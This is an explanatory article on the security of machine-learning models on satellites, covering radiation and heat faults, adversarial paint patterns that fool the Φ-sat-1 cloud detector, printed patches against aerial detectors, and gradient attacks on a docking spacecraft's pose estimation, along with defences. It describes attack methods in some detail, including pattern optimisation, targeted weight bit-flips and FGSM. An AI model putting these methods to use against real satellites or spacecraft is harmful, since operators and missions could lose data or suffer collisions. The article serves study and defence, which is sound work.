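# Security of AI models on satellites: adversarial inputs, radiation and heat faults, and integrity checks

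## AI models on satellites and the ways they can fail

Some satellites now run machine-learning models on their own computers instead of sending everything they record to Earth for analysis. Engineers train each model on the ground, which sets the model's weights, a large set of numbers. The satellite stores the weights in memory and uses them to turn each new input into an output, a step called inference. The computer that runs the model is usually part of the payload, the equipment that does the mission's work, such as a camera. The rest of the spacecraft, called the bus, keeps the satellite powered, pointed and under command.

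Any AI model makes mistakes, and one on a satellite can also fail because someone has crafted its input to mislead it, someone has altered its software or weights, or radiation or heat has corrupted its computation. The wrong answer may look the same in every case, but the defence needed to catch it differs considerably.

### What the models do, and why they run in orbit

The best-documented task is discarding cloudy images. On 3 September 2020, the European Space Agency (ESA) launched Φ-sat-1, an experiment aboard a satellite about the size of a shoebox. Its camera takes far more images than the radio link can comfortably carry, so an onboard chip filters out the cloudy ones, according to ESA's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation*. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes it as the first official successful attempt to run a deep convolutional network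 (a model that passes small learned filters across an image) on a dedicated accelerator chip aboard a satellite. Its successor, Φsat-2, also discards cloudy images, and users can request changes to the thresholds it uses, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*.

Other uses vary widely in maturity. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the University of Liechtenstein and the space-software company AIKO, lists disaster response, diagnosing the spacecraft's own faults, avoiding collisions and planning debris removal alongside saving bandwidth. Navigation is another use, from steering a spacecraft to choosing a landing point on the Moon. Some of these uses have reached orbit. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) notes that KITSUNE, a small Japanese satellite, carries a wildfire detector on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. But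 *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers had tested most applications only in simulation or on test benches, and that models which look for anomalies in a satellite's health data still only advise human operators.

Limited bandwidth is the main reason to put the model in space. Gianluca Furano, who led ESA's work on onboard computing, said in eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip* in autumn 2020 that each generation of sensors produces about 100 times as much data as the last, while the capacity to download it grows by a factor of three to five. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, and the Φ-sat-1 team expected to save some 30% of bandwidth by dropping cloudy frames. The other reason is delay, because a satellite in low orbit can reach a ground station only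 during scheduled contact windows. The project's partners forecast that an onboard model could alert local responders to a fire in minutes, compared with hours for analysis on the ground.

### Commercial chips and hardened chips

The model on Φ-sat-1 runs on the Intel Movidius Myriad 2, a vision chip also used in smart cameras and a $99 selfie drone. The chip is commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware, meaning ordinary electronics not designed for the radiation of space. The alternative is a radiation-hardened chip, whose maker has changed the circuit or the manufacturing process so that the chip withstands radiation.

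Hardening a processor against radiation takes years and mission planning takes years more, so designers end up choosing from a short and outdated list, according to *Comparative Analysis of Present and Future Space Grade Processors with Device Metrics*. NASA's survey of electronics for small spacecraft reports that hardened processors lag commercial ones by several generations. Aubrey Dunne, chief technology officer of Ubotica, told eeNews Europe that hardened chips can be "up to two decades behind" commercial ones, though his company builds boards around the Myriad 2, a commercial chip, and has an interest in the comparison. Commercial parts also take less time to procure, according to Aerospace Corporation's *Expanding Space Design Options Using COTS* (2024). The case for commercial parts is stronger for neural networks, because the accelerators that run them on a few watts come from the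 commercial market.

Operators mostly give up endurance and predictability. NASA's survey lists a radiation tolerance of about 1 krad (1,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation) for one board with an Nvidia graphics processor, and 100 krad for a computer from the same board manufacturer that has no such processor. The gap varies, as the survey also lists 30 krad for a board built around a newer Nvidia module. Lange and colleagues cite an estimate that one popular commercial module, the Jetson Nano, would last at most two years in low Earth orbit. That may be enough for a cheap satellite with a short mission.

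ESA and Ubotica tested the Myriad 2 in radiation beams at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, for 36 hours in late 2018, and it passed without modification. ESA plans to give later boards a circuit that cuts the current when it surges. NASA engineers recommend roughly this approach for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) parts in general, judging each part separately and letting the surrounding system make up for its weaknesses.

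Hardened chips are also improving. *Hello Universe* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory testing the agency's next space processor, promises a large gain in speed. Mobility Engineering's *NASA Starts Testing Microchip's Next Generation Space Processor* gives an early figure of 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. Those chips are old, and the figure does not show how the new processor compares with a current commercial accelerator.

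### One image, from sensor to decision

Φ-sat-1 makes a good specimen because its chain is short. The camera records a scene in many bands of visible and infrared light. Software prepares the data and passes three of those bands to the network in tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network, CloudScout, calculates the probability that the tile is cloudy, where "cloudy" means that clouds cover at least 70% of it. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) writes the whole thing as

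$$y = f(x;\theta)$$

where *x* is the image, *θ* the weights, *f* the calculation and *y* the answer. If *y* = 1, the satellite discards the image and never transmits it.

In tests on the Myriad 2 with images from an earlier satellite, *CloudScout* (2020) reports 92% accuracy, an inference time of 325 milliseconds and a power draw of 1.8 watts. Its designers worried most about false positives, clear images that the network labels cloudy, because the satellite then permanently loses a good image. They doubled the penalty for that error during training and reduced the false positive rate to 1%. The network still misclassified eight of 24 deliberately difficult scenes, which had salt lakes or snowy mountains among the clouds. It gave one tile completely covered by fog a 1% probability of cloud. These errors occurred without an attack or a particle strike, so a wrong answer from this model is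 weak evidence of either.

The results from orbit are encouraging but limited. During the first checks, the satellite kept every image with the model's classification so that people on the ground could compare them. Ubotica's *Satellite Successfully Applies AI to Process Earth Observation Imagery In-flight* (2020) reported that the initial data showed the model had sorted the images correctly. That comparison is no longer possible once a satellite starts deleting the images its model rejects.

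Every symbol in the formula can be a source of failure. An attacker can change *x* by arranging something on the ground. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) computed a pattern that biased a detector towards detecting cloud when superimposed on a cloudless scene. Such a scene can produce a wrong answer even when the camera, memory and chip all work perfectly.

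An intruder who controls the payload's computer could also edit an image after the camera takes it and before it reaches the model. Lange and colleagues describe how radiation degrades image sensors and, over long exposure, raises their dark current, the signal a sensor produces without light. Some of that damage is permanent and affects every later image.

The weights *θ* and the code that carries out *f* can also be altered. CloudScout occupies only 2.1 megabytes, and its designers kept it small so that operators could replace the weights by radio command during the mission. *CCN1 Space Qualification and Reference Design for Myriad 2 Video Processor* (Dunne, 2022), a later work for ESA, describes sending only the changes, which reduced the upload for one 47-megabyte model to a 3.6-megabyte package that the satellite uses to patch and compile the model. An attacker could use the same update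 route to install their own weights. A particle strike can also alter a stored weight, and the error then affects every image until that memory is rewritten.

An error in the chip's working memory during an inference can corrupt the calculation while leaving the stored weights intact. The next image may be processed correctly, which makes such faults hard to reproduce. The chip can also overheat. Lange and colleagues give a range of −150 to +150 °C for the surface of a satellite in low orbit, and the electronics add their own heat, with no air to carry it away. When Dunne's team examined Myriad 2 boards after a radiation test, they found memory bits that kept failing, and failed more often as the temperature rose. Memory cells leak charge faster when they are warm. Heat and radiation can therefore make each other's effects worse, so testing for only one may make the hardware seem more reliable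 than it is.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The pattern from Du and colleagues is one example, and an edited file that looks normal to a person would be another. To find an effective alteration, an attacker typically searches for the change in the input *x* that changes the output *y* the most.

How easily an attacker can find an adversarial input depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate directly which changes to the input matter. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this information and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build a substitute, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real model. Outsiders have few chances to query a model on a satellite, but a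 published architecture or public training set makes it easier to build a good substitute, and missions that began as research projects often have both.

Two further attacks happen during training. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false. A backdoor trains the model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, so it passes ordinary tests. In both cases the weights are flawed before they reach the satellite, so an onboard check that compares them with the approved copy will find no difference.

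Shigol and colleagues scored the risk of such attacks across many satellite applications and ranked attacks on integrity, which make the output wrong, highest. They judged anti-jamming control and fault detection from telemetry especially exposed. They based the ranking on published attack results, mostly from other fields, and on a questionnaire guided by a language model. The ranking is a structured estimate that nobody has tested against a satellite.

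### Radiation

The particles that disrupt electronics in Earth orbit come from three sources. The Sun emits them steadily in the solar wind and in bursts during flares and coronal mass ejections. Galactic cosmic rays arrive from outside the solar system. The rest come from the Van Allen belts, rings of charged particles held in place by the Earth's magnetic field. Over South America and the southern Atlantic, the field is weaker and the inner belt comes closest to the ground. Satellites in low orbit that cross this region, called the South Atlantic Anomaly, experience a large share of their radiation errors there.

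Total ionising dose, the radiation a chip has absorbed over time, slowly degrades the transistors until the chip drifts out of specification or stops working. The krad figures above measure tolerance of this dose, and are little help in judging how well a chip withstands the sudden effects of individual particles.

The mildest sudden effect is the single-event upset (SEU), in which one particle deposits enough charge to flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse without damaging the hardware. If the particle flips several neighbouring memory cells, the event is called a multiple-cell upset (MCU). MCUs matter because the usual protection, error-correcting code (ECC), stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair only a limited number of flips at a time. Latch-up is more dangerous because the particle triggers a short circuit inside the chip, and the current can destroy the chip unless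 something cuts the power. Lange and colleagues warn that circuits tolerate less radiation as manufacturers make them smaller.

Where an upset occurs matters as much as how often upsets happen. In Dunne's proton tests, the Myriad 2's main memory, which has ECC, was several orders of magnitude more resilient than its other memories and caches, the small, fast stores next to the processor. A small star-tracking network with 308 kilobytes of weights was more prone to errors than networks at least 30 times its size. Dunne tentatively suggests that the small network's weights fit in the caches and stay there, while each pass of a larger network flushes the caches and fetches fresh copies from protected memory. Shrinking a model, the standard advice for satellites, may therefore make it more prone to errors.

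*On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) sorts the visible results into bit flips, crashes and silent data corruption. A crash is disruptive, but operators notice it and restart the machine. Silent data corruption is a wrong result with no crash and no error message. On a satellite that filters out cloudy images, it could cause the system to delete a clear image without leaving a trace.

Researchers have studied these failures relatively little. Lange and colleagues examined 63 papers on onboard machine learning. Of these, 29 never mention radiation, seven report results from orbit, and three evaluate a way of making the model more robust to natural hazards.

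### Faults without aim, and attacks with it

A stray particle may hit any of the roughly 17 million bits in CloudScout's 2.1 megabytes. If only a small fraction of those bits could change the model's output for a given image, most strikes will have no noticeable effect. In their experiments, Lange and colleagues similarly found that not all faults are as devastating as some earlier work had claimed. Errors are more common over the South Atlantic, in unprotected caches and in warm memory, but this clustering is unrelated to which weights matter most or which image an operator most needs.

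An attacker who has the weights can work out which of the 17 million bits do the most damage when changed, change those, and wait for the satellite to pass over the target location. Error-correcting memory won't detect the change if the attacker overwrites the weights through ordinary software writes, because the hardware computes new ECC bits for each value written. Having three computers vote on an answer corrects the error when a particle strikes one of them, but all three will agree on the wrong answer if they receive the same crafted scene or run the same tampered model.

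Engineers often measure robustness by fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors in software or hardware to see how a system responds. Injecting errors at random gives a fair estimate of how often radiation will spoil an output, but it does not establish an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do by choosing which bits to flip, even with the same number of flips.

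## Patterns on the ground that fool an onboard cloud detector

An attacker can mislead a satellite's cloud detector without access to the satellite by altering something on the ground. The camera records the change accurately, but the network labels the clear scene cloudy. A satellite that discards cloudy images, as Φ-sat-1 does, then deletes the image before anyone on Earth sees it. A painted pattern is still there on the next pass, whereas a flipped bit in the network may disappear when the software reloads the weights.

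In 2021, Du and colleagues designed ground patterns to fool their own copy of CloudScout, the cloud-detection network on Φ-sat-1, but tested them only on a computer. Other groups have printed smaller patterns and photographed them from drones and balconies, which gives some idea of what would still work outdoors.

### What the detector sees

Du and colleagues used images from Sentinel-2A, a European satellite that records 13 spectral bands, each a range of visible or infrared wavelengths. CloudScout uses three of them: band 1 at the violet end of the spectrum, band 2 (blue) and band 8 (near infrared). Clouds stand out in these bands, and a network with only three inputs fits on a small onboard computer.

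An ordinary colour picture uses bands 2 (blue), 3 (green) and 4 (red), and shares only the blue band with the detector. A surface could therefore register as cloud in the detector but look like a hillside in the colour picture, if someone can find materials with the right reflectance in every band.

Du and colleagues built their copy from 2,052 tiles cut from 513 Sentinel-2A images, each tile 512 pixels (about 10 km) across. It reached 95% accuracy with a false positive rate of 2.5%, so it is a fair stand-in for the original, though it does not have the same weights as the model used on the satellite.

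### Optimising a pattern that someone could paint

An optimiser working on raw pixel values can ask for anything, including a surface that is brilliant in one band and black in the next. No paint may behave like that. Du and colleagues therefore started from materials. They measured 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer, multiplied each reading by a standard spectrum of sunlight, and averaged the result over each Sentinel-2A band, so that every paint became a list of 13 numbers. The pattern is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, and each cell is a mixture:

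$$p_{ij} = C\,\sigma(a_{ij})$$

Here *C* is the table of paint measurements and *a* holds 80 adjustable numbers for the cell in row *i* and column *j*. The function *σ* turns those numbers into positive proportions that add up to one, so the cell remains a blend of real paints whatever values the optimiser gives *a*.

The software pastes the pattern into 2,000 clear scenes at random positions and angles, with random changes in brightness and some noise, and runs the detector on each. This is a white-box attack, so the software can calculate how to adjust the proportions, again and again, to reduce a total penalty:

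$$L = \Psi + \alpha\Phi + \beta\Omega$$

*Ψ* shrinks as the detector becomes more confident of cloud. *Φ* is the average distance between each cell and the nearest single paint, so lowering it reduces the need for mixing. *Ω* measures how much the pattern differs from a chosen landscape in the three visible bands, so lowering it camouflages the pattern. The attacker uses the weights *α* and *β* to set how much *Φ* and *Ω* count. The detector stays fixed throughout.

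Du and colleagues then tried the patterns on 400 other clear scenes, all of which the detector had judged correctly beforehand.

| Requirement on the pattern | Clear scenes labelled cloudy | Average cloud probability |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0% | 0.05 |
| Any reflectance allowed | 97% | 0.95 |
| Paint mixtures | 88% | 0.83 |
| Paint mixtures, close to single paints | 81% | 0.75 |
| Paint mixtures, camouflaged as hills | 86% | 0.80 |
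| Paint mixtures, camouflaged as desert | 75% | 0.73 |
| Close to single paints, camouflaged as hills | 72% | 0.70 |
| Close to single paints, camouflaged as desert | 63% | 0.61 |

Restricting the pattern to real paints weakens the attack surprisingly little. Camouflaging the pattern weakens the attack more in desert than in hills, but the most practical pattern for a desert still fools the detector in well over half the scenes.

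The pattern covers less than 4% of the tile, whereas real cloud must cover 70% for the tile to count as "cloudy". The network has evidently learned to respond to something other than how much of the tile is white, and the optimiser produced a pattern that exploits this.

One large, continuous pattern works much better than several small ones. When Du and colleagues divided the same area among four smaller patterns placed close together, the success rate fell from 81% to 38%. Scattering the four patterns lowered it to 13%. Using six small patterns, which covered 50% more area, raised it to no more than 37%.

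The tables compare the optimised pattern with an untouched scene, but not with a plain white or randomly coloured square of the same size. Some of the effect might therefore come from placing any large, bright, artificial object in the tile.

### What happened when people printed the patterns

Outdoor tests usually use cars, since a patch for a car roof is cheap to print. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on car roofs and laid printed strips on the ground around cars. They photographed the cars from a balcony 40 m up and from a drone at 60 m. In the paper's illustrated examples, which are not averages, the strips cut the detector's confidence in one car from 0.914 to 0.288, and roof patches cut it for two other cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. All three scores fell below 0.5, the team's threshold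 for counting a detection.

A year later, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), from RAND and Georgetown University, reached the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They had a drone follow a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m), with and without printed patches in the scene. They attacked four versions of a standard detector and found the patches "entirely ineffective". During the tests, the sun glared off the bodywork, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees hid parts of it. They caution that they did not explore the settings systematically and judged some of the footage by eye.

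The two teams prepared their patches differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Du, Chen and colleagues optimised each patch on hundreds of photographs of the street or car park they meant to attack, taken from the same height. Hartnett and colleagues used existing image collections, none of which showed the test site or the Jeep. The closest match was a set of drone images of a military vehicle in the Californian desert, filmed in a similar style; the others came from satellites and aircraft. An attacker who wants to hide one known place can optimise a patch on photographs of that place, as Du, Chen and colleagues did.

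Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the benefit of optimising a patch for a single view. In a simulated city, a patch with unrestricted colours, optimised for one overhead frame of one vehicle, made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A patch optimised for every vehicle, height and position made it miss 6.5%. Du and colleagues designed their cloud pattern to work in 2,000 different landscapes, so a pattern fitted to one valley might work better than the results in the table, or might need less paint.

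Shrestha and colleagues also tested the assumption that real inks weaken an attack. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were 46% less vivid than the requested ones. Patches optimised for the printer's actual colours still beat those optimised for an idealised set on three of six models that outline objects, though they did worse on some other models. Limiting the colours an attacker can use is therefore unreliable protection.

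The study's physical test, which used printed decals on scale-model vehicles, produced no successes. But the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted in simulation, because its result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3%.

Woo and Lee (2026) credit the table of physical results in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* to an earlier work, and the sites, heights and patch sizes match those of Du, Chen and colleagues, so the table does not appear to be independent support for the 2021 car experiment. The digital tests are more informative because they include a comparison with random patches, which the cloud study lacks. Patches optimised for car roofs cut the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 56% to 6%. Random patches in the same place cut it to 20%, so most of the drop came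 from having any patch there at all.

### How far the attack carries to orbit

A satellite is hundreds of kilometres away, so a patch has to be far larger to register. The sharpest satellite images that Hartnett and colleagues used for training have pixels 30 cm across. A roof patch from the 2021 car experiment would cover about four by three of these pixels, too few to show any of its design. At the 20 m resolution of the cloud study, the patch would cover a small fraction of one pixel.

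This is why the cloud pattern is so big. Its 100 cells, at one pixel each, make a square 2 km on a side, which would take 4 km² of paint. Du and colleagues call this "well within the realm of possibility" and point out that airports and solar farms can be much larger. They say they did not build it because of the cost and because they could not arrange for a real satellite to photograph it.

The size depends on the camera. Shrestha and colleagues express the relation as

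$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

where *R* is the number of cells along one side of the pattern, *g* the width of ground that one pixel covers, *s* the width of the pattern and *ρ* the number of cells that fall within one pixel's width. For the cloud pattern at 20 m resolution, *ρ* is 1. With a camera whose pixels cover 60 m, *ρ* rises to 3, and every pixel averages nine cells into one. To recover the original design, the attacker would have to paint a square 6 km on a side. Even at 20 m, the camera's pixels will rarely line up with the painted cells, so most pixels will blend several neighbours.

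Air changes the colours of the painted pattern before its light reaches the satellite. The detector was trained on reflectance measured at the top of the atmosphere, which includes light scattered by the air. The paint values come from swatches under uniform light, adjusted for sunlight reaching the ground. Air scatters short wavelengths most, and two of the detector's three bands are at that end of the spectrum. Du and colleagues simulate changes in lighting with random scaling and noise, but do not model the scattering. An attacker could add a model of it to the optimisation, so the omission is more a gap in the evidence than an obstacle to the attack.

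The standard sunlight spectrum also assumes a single height of the Sun. A real pattern would have to work on uneven ground as the Sun's angle changes through the year and the paint fades and collects dust. It is unclear whether training a pattern for bad conditions helps. Woo and Lee trained some patches with simulated rain, fog and snow and concluded that this did not help, because these patches lowered the detector's confidence less than others did. However, the weather-trained patches reduced its average precision slightly more.

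The attacker's need to know the model is a larger obstacle. Du and colleagues gave the attacker the exact weights, which they consider realistic because CloudScout's designers published its architecture and described its training data. Someone with only those details would have to design the pattern using a substitute model, and Du and colleagues did not test whether such a pattern would also fool CloudScout. Success on another model is uncertain. Shrestha and colleagues tested one patch on two models that had not been used to optimise it, and it raised the failure rate by about 60 percentage points on one and by less than 2 on the other.

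Newer research aims to make such transfer more dependable. *GeoThreat* (2026) optimises altered images against several models at once, and its targets are large models that interpret satellite images and answer in words. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) notes that attacks through a substitute model generally assume the attacker has some of the original data and access to the target's outputs. A cloud filter might leak its outputs if the operator publishes its images, because a missing tile on a clear day reveals that the model labelled it cloudy. Neither paper attacks a model running on a satellite.

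An attacker would also have to hide 4 km² of paint. The camouflage matches the landscape only in three visible bands and at 20 m resolution, so from an aeroplane or in a sharper satellite image it would look like a grid of painted squares. Other satellites could photograph the work in progress. Real clouds move, but the detector would report this one in the same place on every pass. An operator who compared rejected tiles with weather data, or downloaded a random sample of them, would have a good chance of noticing.

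Hartnett and colleagues sensibly propose asking of any such attack whether something simpler would work as well. A tarpaulin hides a vehicle from every camera overhead, while the cloud pattern hides a tile 10 km wide, but only from satellites that run a vulnerable detector and discard what it rejects. The pattern would make most sense for someone with a large site to conceal, a single satellite to worry about and a plausible reason to cover several square kilometres of ground.

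There is no sign that anyone has tried to fool a satellite's cloud detector with patterns on the ground. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023, since extended to cover events up to 2026) compiles more than 200 publicly reported satellite security incidents. It classes attacks on satellites' machine-learning models as emerging and prospective, separate from the kinds of incident known to have happened. A successful attack of this sort would be hard to spot, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for jamming.

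### Making the detector harder to fool

Du and colleagues tried three changes to the detector and optimised a new pattern against each. Two of the changes roughly doubled the size of the network, but the patterns still succeeded in 62% and 75% of scenes, compared with 81% for the original detector. The third change gave the detector all 13 spectral bands, and the success rate dropped to 4%.

They suggest that the attacker finds it harder to bias 13 channels at once. The paints are probably part of the reason too, since a mixture that matches cloud in three bands will differ from it in some of the others. If so, the defence would be weaker against an intruder who can set every band freely by editing the image file on board, as in the attacks on docking cameras. The 13-band detector was slightly less accurate on ordinary scenes, and it needs a more capable computer on the satellite. For a mission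 that already records the extra bands, it still looks like the best-supported defence against a painted pattern.

They did not try adversarial training, the most common general defence. The idea is to attack the model while training it, so that it learns the right answer for altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. In the notation used earlier for CloudScout,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

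The inner step searches for the permitted alteration *δ* that causes the largest error *ℓ*, where *y* is now the correct answer. The outer step adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce that error. For the cloud detector, this would mean pasting newly optimised paint patterns into clear scenes and training the network to classify those scenes as clear.

Training the model on altered images suits satellites because the extra work is done on the ground and the finished network needs no more computing power to run. Its weakness is that the model learns to resist the alterations its trainers thought of and may not resist others. Hartnett and colleagues argue that defenders in general are at a disadvantage because an attacker can switch to a newer method.

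*Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2023) trains a separate network to counter an attack that adds realistic fake clouds to an image so that a model fails to detect the main objects in it. The network cleans each image before it reaches the model, and the attack and the network are trained in alternation. On a satellite, the network would have to run on every image, which uses time and power that the mission may not have.

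### Detecting altered images on a small computer

Another option is to leave the model alone and raise an alarm when an input looks suspicious. Bouhlal and Brust tested this at the German Aerospace Center in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (2026). They built their detector for a model that outlines ships in satellite images, though their motivation was uncrewed aircraft. They used a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact Nvidia computer for autonomous machines.

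They altered 10,000 images with each attack and compared them with 10,000 originals. Two of the methods used the ship model's internals to calculate a faint, damaging change to the pixels. The rest were cruder: blur, random noise, scattered black and white pixels, and inverted brightness. Bouhlal and Brust then collected three kinds of evidence:

- properties of the image, such as its fine texture, its mix of spatial frequencies and how much it changes under JPEG compression;
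- the behaviour of the ship model, including the probabilities it produced and how long its operations took;
- the state of the computer, including processor load, temperature and power draw.

For each attack, they trained a classifier on each kind of evidence to separate altered images from originals. The image properties were much more informative than the ship model's behaviour, though the behaviour was still useful. For the simpler of the two calculated attacks, the classifier trained on image properties caught 2,994 of 3,000 altered images and raised 14 false alarms on 3,000 originals. For the stronger attack, the corresponding classifier caught all 3,000 and raised seven false alarms.

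The hardware readings did not help detect attacks, scoring close to 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bouhlal and Brust suspect that background activity hides any trace of the attack because the monitoring tool covers the whole computer. They cite an earlier study that detected up to 99% of attacks by counting cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory, so finer measurements may work on some hardware.

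The near-perfect scores need some caution. Each classifier faced the same attack, at the same strength, that it had trained on, and nobody designed an attack to evade it. The test also included no harmlessly edited images, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise editing in general. A painted pattern involves no editing, because the camera captures it like the rest of the scene. It also occupies a small part of the image, so it might barely change the texture statistics for the whole picture.

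Bouhlal and Brust describe the system as real-time but give no processing time, memory use or power draw for the detector. The computer's lowest power setting is 15 watts, compared with the 1.8 watts that CloudScout drew on its own chip. Their method of reading the hardware also waited a few seconds after each image for a log file to finish. Those readings contributed nothing, so a satellite version could drop them and keep the image statistics, which are ordinary calculations on pixels. If the satellite kept and transmitted every suspicious image, false alarms would add little to the data a cloud filter sends down, about one extra image in 200 at the rate in the first test.

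## Altered images that mislead a docking spacecraft

A mistake by an onboard cloud filter loses the operator an image, but the same kind of mistake by a neural network steering one spacecraft towards another can cause a collision, because the spacecraft acts on each output before it takes the next picture. Engineers want to use such networks to refuel satellites and remove debris, where the target may be unable to help with the approach.

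From 2022 to 2024, Nabil Aouf, a professor at City St George's, University of London, led a project for ESA on attacks against these networks. In *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) simulated a chaser spacecraft that used a camera and a convolutional network to approach the ocean-monitoring satellite Jason-1. They altered the images to mislead the network, then trained a second network to detect the alterations. All of this took place on computers and in a laboratory.

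### How a wrong pose moves the spacecraft

The network estimates the relative pose, which is the target's position and orientation relative to the chaser. It outputs three coordinates for position and six numbers that together describe orientation. Four numbers would be enough for orientation, but the usual four-number notation has two ways to write each one, and a network with smoothly varying outputs poorly handles jumps between them.

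Wang and colleagues rendered 32,500 images of 13 approaches from a 3D model on NASA's website and kept a fifth of them for testing. On those, the network was wrong by 0.49 m and 0.68 degrees on average. The chaser starts 60 m from Jason-1 and has to stop 10 m away, give or take 1 m. After each image, a simple guidance rule sets its next distance:

$$p_{new} = \begin{cases} p_{est} - 1 & \text{if } p_{est} - p_{tar} \ge 1 \\ p_{tar} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

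Here $p_{est}$ is the estimated distance in metres, $p_{tar}$ is the 10 m goal, and the 1 is the furthest the chaser should move in one step. If the true distance at image *k* is $p_k$ and the network is wrong by $e_k$, the first line becomes

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + e_k - 1$$

so each error goes into the chaser's actual position and the next error adds to it. Suppose the chaser is 40 m away and an attack makes every estimate 3 m too long. The rule puts the chaser at 42 m and then 44 m, when it should be at 39 m and then 38 m. Ordinary errors partly cancel because some are too long and others too short. An attack that always pushes the same way gets no such correction.

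The rule exaggerates the danger in one way, since no real chaser would jump 2 m backwards in response to a false distance. It would fire its thrusters according to that distance, and a constant 3 m error would make it stop 3 m too close to Jason-1. The rule understates the danger in two other ways. It places the chaser exactly at the goal whenever the network estimates that it is nearly there, and it leaves out momentum, which would keep a real spacecraft drifting after a wrong burn.

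### The Fast Gradient Sign Method

To alter the images, Wang and colleagues used a standard white-box attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The original image is *x* and the altered one is *x′*. The loss *L* measures how far the network's answer is from the true pose. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each image value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, and *ε* is the size of the change made to every image value.

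For example, a toy network estimates distance from a three-pixel image as $20x_1 - 30x_2 + 50x_3$. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), it estimates 28 m, while the true distance is 27 m. With the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × (28 − 27) × (20, −30, 50), or (40, −60, 100), and its signs are (+1, −1, +1). If each pixel is changed by *ε* = 0.05 in the direction of its sign, the altered image is (0.55, 0.35, 0.65) and the estimate becomes 33 m, which increases the error from 1 m to 6 m.

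The attack works because all the small changes push the answer in the same direction. Each image in the simulation has 1,071,360 values. In a linear network like the toy one, if every value mattered equally, the coordinated changes would move the answer about 1,000 times as far as random noise of the same size typically would. A network's tolerance of camera noise is therefore poor evidence that it tolerates an attack.

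Wang and colleagues describe the alterations as invisible, but whether a viewer can see them depends on *ε*. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an *ε* of 0.01 is two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An *ε* of 0.5 changes every value by half the full range, which anyone looking at the picture would notice.

### What the attack did to the approach

The average pose error grew with *ε*. Orientation estimates stayed accurate until *ε* reached 0.1 and got much worse above 0.3. To test the effect on guidance, Wang and colleagues started the attack at six distances and continued it for 5, 10, 15 or 20 images, giving 24 runs at each strength. The table lists the number of misses and the accuracy of their detector, which is averaged over three approaches for the simulation.

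| Strength (*ε*) | Runs in which the chaser missed its goal | Images the detector labelled correctly, simulation | Images the detector labelled correctly, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 of 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13 of 24 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2 of 24 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 10 of 24 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 0 of 24 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

Attacks that began later in the approach did more harm, probably because the chaser had less time to recover once the images returned to normal. At the highest strength, an attack that began 60 m away had to last for 20 images to succeed, while one that began at 10 m needed only five.

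The dip at 0.1 is strange, because the weaker attack at 0.05 caused five times as many misses. Each combination of distance and duration appears to have been run only once, so the dip may be due to chance. The counts are a rough guide to how much attack a docking can survive, and 0.05 is not necessarily more dangerous than 0.1.

Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, attacked a network that estimates the pose of a space object, although Wang and colleagues later said they knew of no earlier work on attacks against spacecraft pose estimation. The 2022 study compared three ways of making adversarial images: a repeated version of the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a second network that generates the alterations, and an attack that treats the search as an optimisation problem. The optimisation attack worked best. Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues also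 examined defences and found the model remained vulnerable.

Khadka and colleagues stress that most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, which output a label. An attack on the cloud detector, for example, succeeds only if it changes the answer from "clear" to "cloudy" or the reverse. A pose network outputs continuous numbers, so almost any alteration to the image shifts its estimate slightly, and whether the shift matters depends on how much error the manoeuvre can tolerate. An attacker can also choose alterations that move the estimate towards a particular false pose.

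### Detecting the attack from the network's explanations

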